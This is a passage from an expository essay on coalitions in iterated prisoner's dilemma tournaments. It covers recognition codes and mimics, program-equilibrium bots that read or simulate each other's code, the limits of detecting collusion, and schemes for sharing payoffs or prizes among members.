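The weaker condition leaves the coalition open to gradual replacement. For example, a population might start with 90 per cent loyal members, 5 per cent mimics and 5 per cent outsiders, with loyal members and outsiders always fighting. The outsiders nearly disappear within a few generations, but only the loyal members lose payoff by fighting them. By the end, the ratio of loyal members to mimics is between 5 and 6 per cent lower than at the start. After about a dozen failed invasions of this size, the ratio would be half its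 original value.

Larger invasions can succeed even without mimics. Bendor and Swistak proved that no population playing a single strategy can resist every invading group as large as itself. Strategies that never defect first and always retaliate immediately come close to this limit if matches are long enough. Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its move after scoring 5 or 3 and changes it otherwise, is displaced by unconditional defectors when they make up just over 10 per cent of the population.

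### Recognition codes that evolved

Selection can produce recognition codes without a designer. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) studied 164 strategies in the Moran process, a population model with a fixed number of programs. At each step, the process copies one program, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces a program drawn at random. This continues until only one strategy is left.

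The experiments placed every pair of strategies in populations of 2 to 14 programs. They measured how often a single program took over a population of the other strategy, and how often a strategy resisted such an invader. Three of the 164 strategies were small machines that an evolutionary algorithm had trained for the Moran process itself. In training, half of the starting population played the candidate strategy and half played an opponent.

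Two of the three machines developed a recognition code, although the training did not require one. One opens with cooperate, cooperate, defect. The other plays cooperate, defect, defect against its own copies. After the code, both cooperate with their copies and defect against almost every other strategy. A useful code must include at least one defection, because many cooperative programs would also pass a test consisting only of cooperation.

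The table shows the results for populations of 14, averaged over all opponents. For comparison, it includes Collective Strategy, a human-designed program that cooperates on the first move, defects on the second, and then cooperates with any opponent that made the same two moves. If scores made no difference, a single invader would take over in 7.1 per cent of the runs, and the other 13 programs would resist it in 92.9 per cent.

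| Strategy | Successful resistance | Rank as resister | Rank as invader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | 99.8% | 1 | 23 |
| First trained machine, with code | 99.7% | 2 | 46 |
| Second trained machine, with code | 99.5% | 3 | 30 |
| Third trained machine, without code | 95.9% | 13 | 16 |

The best invader took over in 21.0 per cent of the runs. It had no apparent code and came from training for high scores in ordinary tournaments. The contrast fits the calculation for an equal fighting coalition, in which a program that fights everyone but its own copies does badly when alone and well when in the majority. Training from an even split also favoured codes, because fighting becomes advantageous at about that point.

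It is less clear why the third machine developed no code. Its training included 1 per cent noise, which makes codes less reliable, but it was also a smaller machine and trained in a smaller population. Only one machine was trained in each set-up, so the difference could also be due to chance. Knight and colleagues expect that more noise might weaken strategies that use codes.

They also suggest that a program could combine both strengths by fighting only once its own kind is numerous enough. The programs that Lee and colleagues designed typically do this. Each uses its first ten turns against an opponent to work out how that opponent plays and whether it is the same kind of program. These programs commonly cooperate with other kinds of programs while in the minority and defect against them once in the majority.

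In simulations with 100 programs and 5 per cent noise, none of six well-known strategies ever displaced the new program. A single copy of the new program took over populations of each of these strategies more often than chance would predict, from about twice as often against win-stay, lose-shift to 58 times as often against unconditional cooperators. Members of a small coalition have a reason to leave if fighting brings them losses. A coalition avoids those losses by fighting only when it is large.

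Both studies show that coalitions can resist outsiders, but neither tested the kind of mimicry that succeeded in 2001 and 2020. Each simulation began with only two strategies, and a mimic profits from a fight between two others.

### Ordinary members under selection

In a led coalition, ordinary members also have to survive exploitation by their leader. Without noise, they usually lose too many points to do so. With noise, members of the Southampton coalition did surprisingly well. Rogers and colleagues added a leader and between one and four ordinary members to their 18 test programs, with 10 per cent noise and the BCH code. The scores are averages per turn.

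| Ordinary members | Leader | Ordinary members' average | Best outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.344 | 2.219 | 2.347 |
| 2 | 2.427 | 2.246 | 2.298 |
| 3 | 2.503 | 2.272 | 2.256 |
| 4 | 2.568 | 2.294 | 2.218 |

With four ordinary members, membership was worth the sacrifice because noise lowered outsiders' scores so much. Among the test programs alone, the best score fell from 2.888 without noise to 2.410 with it.

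A coalition can outscore the outsiders and still not be internally stable, because a member that leaves also makes the coalition smaller. The best outsider in all four cases was Gradual. If one of four ordinary members left and its author entered Gradual instead, she could expect about 2.256 points, the best outsider's score against a coalition with three ordinary members. This is less than the 2.294 she would get by staying. With three ordinary members, she would get about 2.298 by leaving and 2.272 by staying. These estimates ignore the effect of a second Gradual program on the field, but they suggest that the coalition became internally stable only with the fourth ordinary member.

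Rogers and colleagues also tested whether other tournament formats would stop the coalition. They took three formats from a 2006 study by Baranski and colleagues:

- In the *ecological* format, high scorers gain copies after each round robin until one program has taken over.
- *Remove worst overall* eliminates the program with the lowest total over all round robins so far, until one is left.
- *Remove worst* eliminates the lowest scorer of the latest round robin.

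All three formats rely on exploited members scoring badly and dropping out. Rogers and colleagues report that Baranski and colleagues found each format moderately effective against coalitions without noise. The next table shows how often a coalition program won with 10 per cent noise.

| Ordinary members | Single round robin | Ecological | Remove worst overall | Remove worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
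| 1 | 48% | 61% | 77% | 46% |
| 2 | 86% | 77% | 100% | 49% |
| 3 | 92% | 88% | 100% | 51% |
| 4 | 96% | 94% | 100% | 55% |

Removing the program with the lowest overall total helped the coalition, because the weakest programs were outsiders and the coalition's share of the field grew as they disappeared. The coalition did worst when a single bad round robin could eliminate a program, because chance then had more influence. Even so, with four ordinary members, the most successful outsider won only 20 per cent of these tournaments. When Rogers and colleagues repeated the round robins to reduce the role of chance, the coalition did better in all three formats.

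These percentages count wins by the coalition and don't show how long its ordinary members survived. Once the outsiders have gone, selection works against the members. If leaders make up a share l of the remaining population, and recognition works perfectly, the average scores are

- leader: 3l + 5(1 − l) = 5 − 2l
- ordinary member: 3(1 − l) = 3 − 3l.

The leaders are always ahead by 2 + l points a turn, so they replace the ordinary members and end up cooperating with their own copies. At best, the ordinary members outlast the outsiders.

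Li and colleagues avoid this because the leaders in their coalition keep turning into ordinary members. They tested the design on a grid of 200 by 200 sites, where every program plays its eight neighbours and each site is taken over by the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Starting with a fifth of the sites, the coalition beat each of six other strategies within 200 generations. Starting with half of the sites, it eliminated tit-for-tat after 13 generations.

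The coalition spreads through leaders at the edges of its territory. Such a leader may have five coalition neighbours and three that play tit-for-tat. If k of the five are ordinary members and the match is long, it earns about

5k + 3(5 − k) + 3 × 1 = 18 + 2k

points a turn. A tit-for-tat program surrounded by its own kind earns 8 × 3 = 24. The leader therefore needs more than three ordinary members among its neighbours to expand, which is why the coalition has to consist mostly of ordinary members. Their own low scores do little harm, because only the highest scorer in a neighbourhood spreads, and this is often a leader of the same coalition.

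Li and colleagues did not test a variant that always stays a leader. Such a variant would pass the membership test and exploit the ordinary members around it. If it replaced the original design, no ordinary members would be left, and the coalition would lose the advantage that lets it expand.

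## Telling loyal members from mimics

The membership test in that coalition is five opening moves, which any program can make. A coalition's programs can also watch how an opponent plays for the rest of the match or, if the tournament allows it, read the opponent's code. Each kind of test catches different breaches. The breach that gains a program the most points, not fighting outsiders, is the hardest to catch.

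### A signal and its imitators

The economist Arthur Robson described the simplest case in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990). A mutant appears in a population where everyone defects in a one-turn prisoner's dilemma. It sends a signal nobody else uses, cooperates with opponents that send the same signal, and defects against all others. Robson called this a secret handshake. The mutant gets 1 point against the defectors, the same as they get against each other, but 3 points against other mutants, so it spreads.

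The signal is just as useful to a mimic that sends it and then defects. If h is the share of handshake programs and m the share of mimics, the average scores are

- old defector: 1
- handshake program: 1 + 2h − m
- mimic: 1 + 4h.

Mimics outscore both other types as long as any handshake programs remain. For example, a population might start with 10 per cent handshake programs and 0.1 per cent mimics.

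| Generation | Old defectors | Handshake programs | Mimics | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 77.6% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 1.10 |
| 8 | 46.0% | 51.2% | 2.8% | 1.57 |
| 11 | 6.4% | 76.3% | 17.3% | 2.56 |
| 14 | 0.4% | 42.8% | 56.8% | 2.10 |
| 17 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 96.6% | 1.10 |

The handshake programs displace the old defectors, and the mimics then displace the handshake programs. Soon everyone defects again, but the old signal no longer identifies cooperators. A mutant with a new signal could restart the cycle.

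Whether this collapse happens depends on the game. Robson also considered games with two equilibria, one of them better for everybody. In these games, a handshake can permanently move the population to the better equilibrium, because nobody gains by sending the signal and then playing something else. Cooperation between two members in a long match is more like these games, since a member that defects early loses more from retaliation than it gains. But fighting outsiders is closer to the one-turn dilemma, because a member that doesn't do it faces no retaliation.

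The same problem arises in biology with the green-beard effect. William Hamilton described the idea in 1964, and Richard Dawkins named it in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. The gene spreads because the help goes to other carriers. But a mutant that has the beard without the helpfulness receives help without giving any, so it spreads even faster.

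A green beard can last if the signal is hard to separate from the help. David Queller and colleagues reported a case in 2003 in a slime mould, whose single cells gather into a common body when they run out of food. One of its genes produces a surface protein that sticks to the same protein on other cells. The protein both identifies a cell and pulls its neighbours along, so a cell that lacks it tends to be left behind. In a tournament, a program can play a coalition's opening code without helping the other members afterwards.

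Rogers and colleagues compare their own team to kin selection, in which animals help their relatives. The comparison fits a team with a single author, because its programs all serve the same interest. Programs by different authors that share only an opening sequence of moves are more like an example of the green-beard effect, in which unrelated animals help others that carry the same visible trait. The opening excludes programs that don't play it, but it can't be used to detect any of the five forms of internal defection.

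### Watching the opponent during the match

Both the Southampton team and CosaNostra kept checking their opponents after the opening moves. Southampton's separate codes protected only against outsiders, but its check for unexpected defections also caught a member that exploited another.

CosaNostra's programs repeat their recognition exchange at changing intervals. In each exchange, the Godfather cooperates once while the Hitman defects, and the Godfather's next two moves encode the length of the coming interval. The Godfather must then defect 5, 12, 16 or 23 times in a row while the Hitman cooperates, until the next exchange. This procedure also detects a Hitman that refuses to submit.

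The repeated exchanges make accidental matches unlikely. An outsider that cooperates at random in one move out of ten has about a 1.2 per cent chance of getting through one full interval, and about a 0.014 per cent chance of getting through two. Because of the repeated checks, the Godfather loses about 80 of the 1,000 points it could otherwise take from a Hitman in 200 turns. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests lengthening the intervals as the match goes on, because each successful exchange makes it less likely that the opponent is an outsider.

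Neither system can reveal how a member treats outsiders. A program applies its rule for outsiders only when its opponent fails to send the code, and members send it to each other. A loyal member and a mimic that cooperates with outsiders can therefore make identical moves against every fellow member. A check that uses only those moves cannot tell them apart, however long it runs, and it also cannot tell an impostor from the real leader.

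A coalition could get around part of this by having its members sometimes disguise themselves by withholding the code, although none of the coalitions described so far did. The opponent still sends its own code, so the disguised member can tell that it is facing a supposed fellow member and can check whether that program fights. A mimic can't distinguish the disguised member from an outsider, so it cooperates, and the disguised member then defects against it for the rest of the match. If the opponent is loyal and fights, the disguised member reveals itself with a further signal and starts cooperating.

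In such a match the mimic gets 1 point a turn instead of 3. If m of n programs are members and they use the disguise in a share q of their matches, the expected loss outweighs what the mimic gains from outsiders if

2q(m − 1) > 2(n − m), or q > (n − m)/(m − 1).

To deter mimics, a coalition of 60 among 100 programs would have to use the disguise in more than 68 per cent of its matches, even if the tests took no time and two disguised members never met. A coalition of 20 could not deter mimics this way, because a mimic that every member detects is in the same position as a program that has openly left, and a program scores higher by leaving a coalition of 20. Better detection therefore deters mimics only in a coalition with more than half of the population.

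### Cooperating only with exact copies

A program that can read its opponent's code can look up how the opponent treats outsiders, without having to provoke that behaviour during play.

Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games of this kind in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program, each program receives the code of the others, and the programs then choose the moves. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the best-known example back to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s. They call it CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. (A program can refer to its own text by a standard technique called quining.)

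If one player submits CliqueBot, the other gets 3 points by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a one-turn game, where neither player can retaliate later.

Tennenholtz proved more generally that players can reach any combination of average payoffs in such an equilibrium if they could produce it by choosing moves independently and each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against the most hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1 point. A leader that always exploits an ordinary member gives the member less, so visible code alone can't sustain permanent exploitation either.

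In an equal coalition, exact comparison detects every form of internal defection, including the failure to fight, because identical programs follow the same rules against everyone. In a led coalition, members must accept the leader's code as well as their own, and any author who has a copy of the leader's program can submit it. Exact comparison cannot detect this kind of mimic because it does not show who entered a program.

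Exact copying is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment breaks it, although comments don't change what a program does. If two groups independently wrote programs of this kind, the programs would defect against each other over trivial differences in wording. Members could keep a list of acceptable programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody then has to decide in advance, outside the game, which programs belong on it.

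### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues therefore looked for programs that respond to what an opponent does rather than how its code is written. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms don't prove anything false, no opponent can exploit it.

It is not obvious what happens when FairBot meets FairBot, since each program's move seems to depend on the other's. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove that "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument for FairBot:

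1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true.
3. The formal system can establish step 2 from FairBot's code alone.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.

Both programs find this proof and cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting a program that defects, because FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms. A practical version would search only proofs up to a maximum length, which is enough if the maximum is large.

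FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, and so misses 2 points each time. PrudentBot, a more demanding program, requires a second proof. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. (The second proof may use the additional axiom that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot could not prove that its own copies pass the test.)

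| Points in one turn for | against always cooperate | against always defect | against CliqueBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

To cooperate with FairBot but defect against a program that always cooperates, PrudentBot has to look at how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that no program of this general type can do both if it considers only how its opponent treats it. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it can't tell them apart. Similarly, a mimic makes the same moves as a loyal member in a match between members, so other members can't identify it from those moves.

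For a fighting coalition, this makes FairBot a weaker membership test than CliqueBot. FairBot detects a planned exploitation before the first move, but it would accept a mimic that cooperates with everyone. The coalition would need proof that a member fights all cooperative outsiders, because a mimic could pass a test against one particular outsider by recognising that program's code and fighting only that program. Barasz and colleagues list conditions about all programs of some kind among their open problems.

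### Cooperating on a simulation

Proofs are hard to find for programs that are difficult to interpret, such as large neural networks. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one inside it and neither program ever moves.

Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates immediately, and every program above it copies that move. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 19 simulations long on average. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *prisoners dilemma with visible source code* had sketched the same design in 2013 and asked whether there was any literature on it.

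The small probability ε makes the program slightly exploitable. An opponent that always defects earns 1 + 4ε on average, which is less than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half. To deter opponents that defect only occasionally, ε must be no more than one third. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), programs of this kind also cooperate with programs that search for proofs, so programmers don't have to agree on one method.

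Like FairBot, Oesterheld's program responds only to how its opponent plays against it. It is difficult to extend to more players because a program that simulates two others with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and if ε is below one half, their number can grow without end. Simulating only one randomly chosen player avoids this, but then the program cannot always identify which player to punish.

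*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates this with a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can move 3 points from one of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 takes the 8 points, it ends up with 11, and player 1's punishment only reduces that to 8, which is still more than 6. Player 2's score falls to 5 only if player 3 also stops giving. Player 3 must therefore defect as part of the punishment, and if player 1 sees only that defection, it may punish the wrong player.

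Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine its position in an imaginary repeated game. At the first position, it moves immediately. At any later position, it simulates all the players at every earlier position and responds to the whole history. The simulations end because they always move towards the first position. This method lets players reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the guaranteed minimum.

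Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, simulation can't produce all of Tennenholtz's equilibria. It still works in games like their example, where each player's score is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move.

Punishing a member for cooperating with outsiders raises the same kind of problem, because the cooperation happens in a game between that member and a third program. Programs that simulate all the players could in principle observe it. But they would also have to distinguish a member that disloyally cooperates with outsiders from one that defects against a fellow member as punishment, then interpret each response to that punishment, and so on. Nobody appears to have tried this in a tournament.

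### Tournaments with visible code

In a 2013 tournament, 21 LessWrong users entered programs that each received their opponent's code and then played a single turn. The rules barred entrants from copying each other's code, which ruled out a coalition of identical programs. The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and moved at random, with the winner defecting four times out of five.

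Chance strongly influenced this result. Three programs that cooperated with everyone finished with 24, 26 and 28 points. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the winner had only the third-highest average score. The program with the highest average had cooperated with those three programs in the original tournament and defected against everyone else. The program in second place had not cooperated with anyone. Its author had meant it to cooperate with opponents that simulated it properly, and had expected more such opponents to enter.

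A program that cooperates on evidence of cooperation gains little if few others can provide that evidence, and few entrants managed to write such programs in the time they had. The tournament therefore shows how hard it was to use visible code, but it was a weak test of FairBot and PrudentBot.

While preparing for it, one participant had proposed that programs cooperate if their first 117 characters matched, with each author free to write the rest. Another replied that the rest could change the meaning of the shared part, for instance by redefining "true" as "false". The 2020 mimic got past the clones' check by exploiting a similar gap between the text the check compared and the instructions the computer ran.

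In a tournament that tetronian2 organised in 2014, programs could run their opponents but not read their code. The eleven programs played matches of 100 turns, and low scorers dropped out in stages. In 963 of 1,000 repetitions, the same three programs reached the final stage and cooperated there to the end. All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and generally cooperated if it would.

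Simulation can also deter defection on the last turn, which a program normally can't punish. One participant described a program that cooperates until turn 98 and then simulates the two remaining turns. If the opponent would defect in either, the program defects first and keeps defecting to the end. An opponent written to gain 2 points by defecting on the last turn therefore loses more than that beforehand. The actual entries were less secure. In 32 of the repetitions, one program won by defecting on the second-to-last turn against a finalist whose code didn't account for it.

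### Why no test works for every program

Slany and Kienreich prove that no general method can detect collusion, even with full access to the code. They simplify the problem to deciding, for two given programs and two numbers i and j, whether one program will defect and the other cooperate in each of the j turns after the first i.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Take any program M and construct two players from it:

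- The first player runs M. If M stops, the player cooperates i times and then defects j times.
- The second player cooperates i + j times.

Under the definition, the two players collude only if M halts. A method that could always detect collusion would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method can exist.

Slany and Kienreich acknowledge that the definition is crude, since it counts a program that always defects and one that always cooperates as colluding, even if their programmers have never heard of each other. They conclude that formal methods alone can't settle what counts as collusion. They could not have determined from the code, for example, whether the two low-ranked programs that yielded to their own entry in 2005 did so by arrangement.

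The proof matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it relies on programs that may run forever, whereas tournaments set time limits. Running a 200-turn match is an easy way to find out whether one deterministic program exploits another. Checking how a member behaves towards every possible outsider is also a finite task, but an outsider could play any of 2^200 sequences of moves, far too many to try.

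A coalition can keep out every mimic without a test that classifies all programs correctly, because it can reject any program it can't verify. This will also turn away some loyal members. FairBot works this way when it defects because it hasn't found a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CliqueBot is the extreme case, since it rejects any program whose text differs from its own.

A coalition can also require its members to be written in a form that is easy to check. Barasz and colleagues studied a restricted class of programs, including FairBot and PrudentBot, whose moves depend only on what they can prove about an opponent's behaviour. An algorithm can calculate how any two programs in this class will play against each other, and two of the researchers wrote software that does this.

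An even simpler form is a table that lists, for each of a fixed number of internal states, the program's move and the state that follows each possible reply. To confirm that a member defects against outsiders, the coalition would find every state the program can reach after an opponent fails to send the code, and check that the move listed there is "defect". A program with 16 states has at most 16 entries to check. The check covers all 2^200 sequences because they all lead through the same few states.

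Such a check still relies on the organiser to run the program the coalition examined. It also limits what authors can write. The coalition of 2020 could have ruled out its mimic by requiring completely identical programs, but its authors wanted room to compete with each other later.

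## What sharing the payoff changes

Membership tests are meant to keep rule-breakers out of a coalition, while sharing the payoff is meant to reduce the incentive to break the rules. If part of what a member earns goes to the others, it may no longer gain by breaking the rules. The programs in the tournaments described so far could not hand points to each other directly, so an organiser would have to move points between entries, or authors would have to divide a prize afterwards.

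### How much two members have to share

Suppose that two members each pass a fraction a of their points to the other after every turn. If they make the same move, they earn the same and the payments cancel out. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector keeps 5(1 − a) points and the cooperator receives 5a. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting

- against a cooperator if R ≥ (1 − a)T + aS, or a ≥ (T − R)/(T − S) = 0.4
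- against a defector if aT + (1 − a)S ≥ P, or a ≥ (P − S)/(T − S) = 0.2.

Once a reaches 0.4, a member has no reason to defect, whatever its partner does. With a = 0.5, the row player's points are as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperation of this kind doesn't depend on future turns, so it survives the last turn of a match. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* that players need to share the same amount whether a game has one turn or a known number of turns. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, sharing a quarter of the payoff is enough, because a player who defects gains 1 point and the other loses 3. At the usual payoffs, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and the cooperator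 loses 3, so the players have to share more.

The required share rises quickly if a member spreads its payments over the whole coalition. With m members, each fellow member then receives only a/(m − 1) of what it earns. A member that exploits another keeps 2(1 − a) of its gain and loses 3a/(m − 1) of its income from the victim, so it is deterred only if

a ≥ 2(m − 1)/(2m + 1).

| Members | Share that each has to pass on |
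|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 60 | 98% |

A general formula from Willis and colleagues gives the same figures. The remedy they describe is to pay only the players whose moves affect one's own score. In one of their three-player games, each player's cooperation benefits just one other player. If everyone pays everyone equally, each can keep at most 60 per cent. If each pays only the player it depends on, each can keep 75 per cent, however many players join. Programs that meet in pairs can do this by settling each match separately, and the share then stays at 40 per cent in a coalition of any size.

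### Whether a leader can pay for a sacrifice

The rules of a led coalition require ordinary members to give up points, and the leader might compensate them. Whether the leader gains enough to do so depends on how it and a member would otherwise play against each other.

| Without the sacrifice, both would | Leader's gain per turn | Member's loss per turn |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| defect | 4 | 1 |

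If the leader and a member would otherwise have cooperated with each other, the member needs 3 points to make up for its loss, but the leader has gained only 2. If they would otherwise have defected against each other, any payment between 1 and 4 points leaves both better off. With a payment of 2, the leader ends up with 3 points and the member with 2.

But two programs that can enforce such a payment could also enforce mutual cooperation, which would give them 6 points to divide instead of 5. An author who wants points therefore never has a good reason to arrange permanent exploitation. She would do so only to gain something that depends on her own program's score, such as first place.

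Even then, submission is a wasteful way to move points, because the member gives up 3 and the leader gains only 2. With a tax, the leader gains every point the member gives up. In the earlier example with a leader, 20 ordinary members and 80 outsiders, if the organisers counted transferred points, the members could cooperate with everyone and give the leader 2 points each. This would raise the leader's score from 300 to 340, the same as it gets by exploiting them. Each member would keep 298 points, one more than if it submitted.

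### What a common pool rewards

Members could also put all their points into a common pool and divide it equally. Exploiting a fellow member then reduces the exploiter's own share, because the pair earns 5 points instead of 6. Cooperating with outsiders, however, makes the pool larger.

| What the ordinary members do | Pool of the 21 programs | Share of each |
|---|---|---|
| Submit to the leader and fight outsiders | 3,080 | 146.7 |
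| Submit to the leader but don't fight | 6,280 | 299.0 |
| Cooperate with everyone | 6,300 | 300.0 |

A single member that stops fighting adds 160 points to the pool, or 7.6 for each of the 21 programs. Without a pool, it would keep all 160 itself. But the breach now benefits every other member too, including the leader, so authors who cared only about points would have no reason to prevent it, and each would have a reason to abandon the fight as well.

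Pooling also weakens an author's reason to write a good program. If an evening's work earns 21 more points, she receives only one of them. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that among programs that learn from rewards, shared rewards promote cooperation but can also make individual agents "lazy". Individual rewards correct this but may pull the agents away from the team's goal.

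*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests a mixture of the two on pairs of language models. Team success counts for 0.50 of an agent's reward, the agent's local result for 0.35 and the final result for 0.15, while each query deducts 0.10. If a query helps only the team, the agent gains by making it only when it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. For the pair together, the threshold is 10 points, because the partner receives half of the benefit without any deduction.

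### Paying for the fight with a prize

Fighting lowers the coalition's total points, so its members can't use those points to make up for the loss. They need a reward from outside the game that fighting helps them win.

Suppose that the authors in the example agree to split the prize for first place equally among all 21. Each values the whole prize at 4,200 points, so a share is worth 200 points. Suppose also that one of the outsiders has helpers of its own and would score 359 if nobody fought it, while the coalition's leader would score 340. Each member that fights takes 2 points from this rival, so the leader wins only if at least ten members fight.

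| Members that fight | Rival's score | Who wins | Value to a fighting member | Value to a member that doesn't fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 359 | Rival | – | 297 |
| 9 | 341 | Rival | 137 | 297 |
| 10 | 339 | Leader | 337 | 497 |
| 19 | 321 | Leader | 337 | 497 |
| 20 | 319 | Leader | 337 | – |

If all 20 members fight, any one of them can stop without endangering the prize and gain 160 points. Others have the same reason to stop until only ten are fighting. All ten are needed to win the prize, so a member that stopped would gain 160 points but lose 200. The arrangement can hold here, with half of the members fighting for all. It can equally well fail to start, because a member that fights alone loses 160 points and changes nothing.

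The authors can do better by tying the shares to the results. They can see from the published scores who kept the rule, in time to withhold a share. If members that didn't fight receive nothing, a member that stops fighting loses 200 and gains 160, even when all 20 are fighting.

All this works only if each share is worth more than 160 points, so the whole prize has to be worth more than 21 × 160 = 3,360. If 42 authors divided the prize of 4,200, each would get 100, too little to make the fight against 80 outsiders worthwhile. Uncertainty also reduces the value of a share, so a coalition that wins only half of the time needs a prize twice as large. A smaller prize is enough if outsiders are less cooperative than in the example. If a member could gain only half a point per outsider, as against the Southampton team's test programs, the authors would need a prize worth just over 840 points.

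### Dividing a prize so that nobody leaves

Equal shares may not satisfy members who contribute unequally. For example, a coalition might have a leader and two helpers, A and B, in a tournament that pays 600 for first place and 420 for second. The leader wins nothing alone, comes second with one helper, and comes first with both. The helpers win nothing without the leader.

If the three divide 600 equally, the leader and A get 400 between them. They could drop B, come second and share 420. In game theory, the *core* is the set of divisions that give every subgroup at least as much as it could win by itself, so no subgroup gains by leaving. Here, the leader and A together must receive at least 420, which leaves B at most 180, and the same limit applies to A. An equal split gives each helper 200, so it is outside the core.

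In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide a joint gain. Each member receives its *Shapley value*, which is the average amount it adds to the gain when it joins, taken over all possible orders in which the members could join one by one.

| Order of joining | Leader adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, A, B | 0 | 420 | 180 |
| Leader, B, A | 0 | 180 | 420 |
| A, leader, B | 420 | 0 | 180 |
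| B, leader, A | 420 | 180 | 0 |
| A, B, leader | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, leader | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **340** | **130** | **130** |

This division lies in the core, because the leader and one helper get 470, more than the 420 they could win without the other.

The Shapley division is not always in the core. If one helper were enough for first place, the Shapley values would be 400, 100 and 100. The leader and A could then drop B and divide 600 instead of 500. The only division in the core gives the leader everything, because either helper can replace the other. A coalition with more helpers than it needs therefore has trouble promising them a share, at least if the leader is free to choose among them.

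Equal members can be even harder to satisfy. If any two of three equal members could win the 600 without the third, every pair would have to receive at least 600 to stay in the coalition. Each member belongs to two of the three pairs, so the total would have to be at least 900, but only 600 is available. The core is therefore empty, meaning that under any agreement, some two members can do better by forming a faction.

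Calculating Shapley values requires knowing what every subgroup would have won, and a coalition of 21 has about two million subgroups. In a round robin, however, the result for any subgroup can be worked out from the recorded scores, much as Au did for the coalitions of 2005. If the 20 helpers are identical, only their number matters, and 42 cases are enough.

Willis and colleagues suggest the Shapley value as a measure of fairness, because the transfers that secure cooperation need not be fair. In one of their examples, one player's rewards are three times the other's. The transfers that make both cooperate leave them with equal amounts, and the player with the larger rewards could reasonably object. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) applies the idea to self-interested language-model agents, which negotiate prices for their contributions by reasoning about what each adds. The paper reports better cooperation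 in social dilemmas, longer games and software projects. The agents can't adjust the prices once work has started, even if a partner contributes more or less than expected.

### New ways to cheat

Any rule for sharing gives members a reason to earn less in public. Organisers publish scores, so an author can't conceal her program's points, but she can move them out of the pool. For example, she could enter another program under a false name and let it exploit her pooled program. Compared with mutual cooperation, the pool would lose 3 points a turn, of which her share is one seventh of a point, and her secret program would gain 2. Over 200 turns, she would come out about 371 points ahead. Organisers may not notice a false name, as Slany and Kienreich's invented student shows.

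The 40 per cent threshold assumes that payment is automatic. If members merely promise to pay after the match, a member can defect on a cooperator, collect 5 points and keep them all, so the promise does not reduce the incentive to defect. Willis and colleagues therefore require binding agreements, but they leave open how players would enforce them. They mention legal contracts, smart contracts that a blockchain executes automatically, and programs that inspect or simulate each other before the game. They also require a currency that all players value equally. Points do not meet this requirement if one author wants a high score and another only wants to win.

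A coalition could appoint somebody to collect the payments, but that person may cheat too. *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (2026) models citizens who either pay into a common fund with their neighbours or evade payment. Fair regulators fine the evaders, and corrupt ones take bribes instead. The corrupt regulators' fees depend on how many of the citizens they supervise still pay, so they lose part of their income if evasion spreads.

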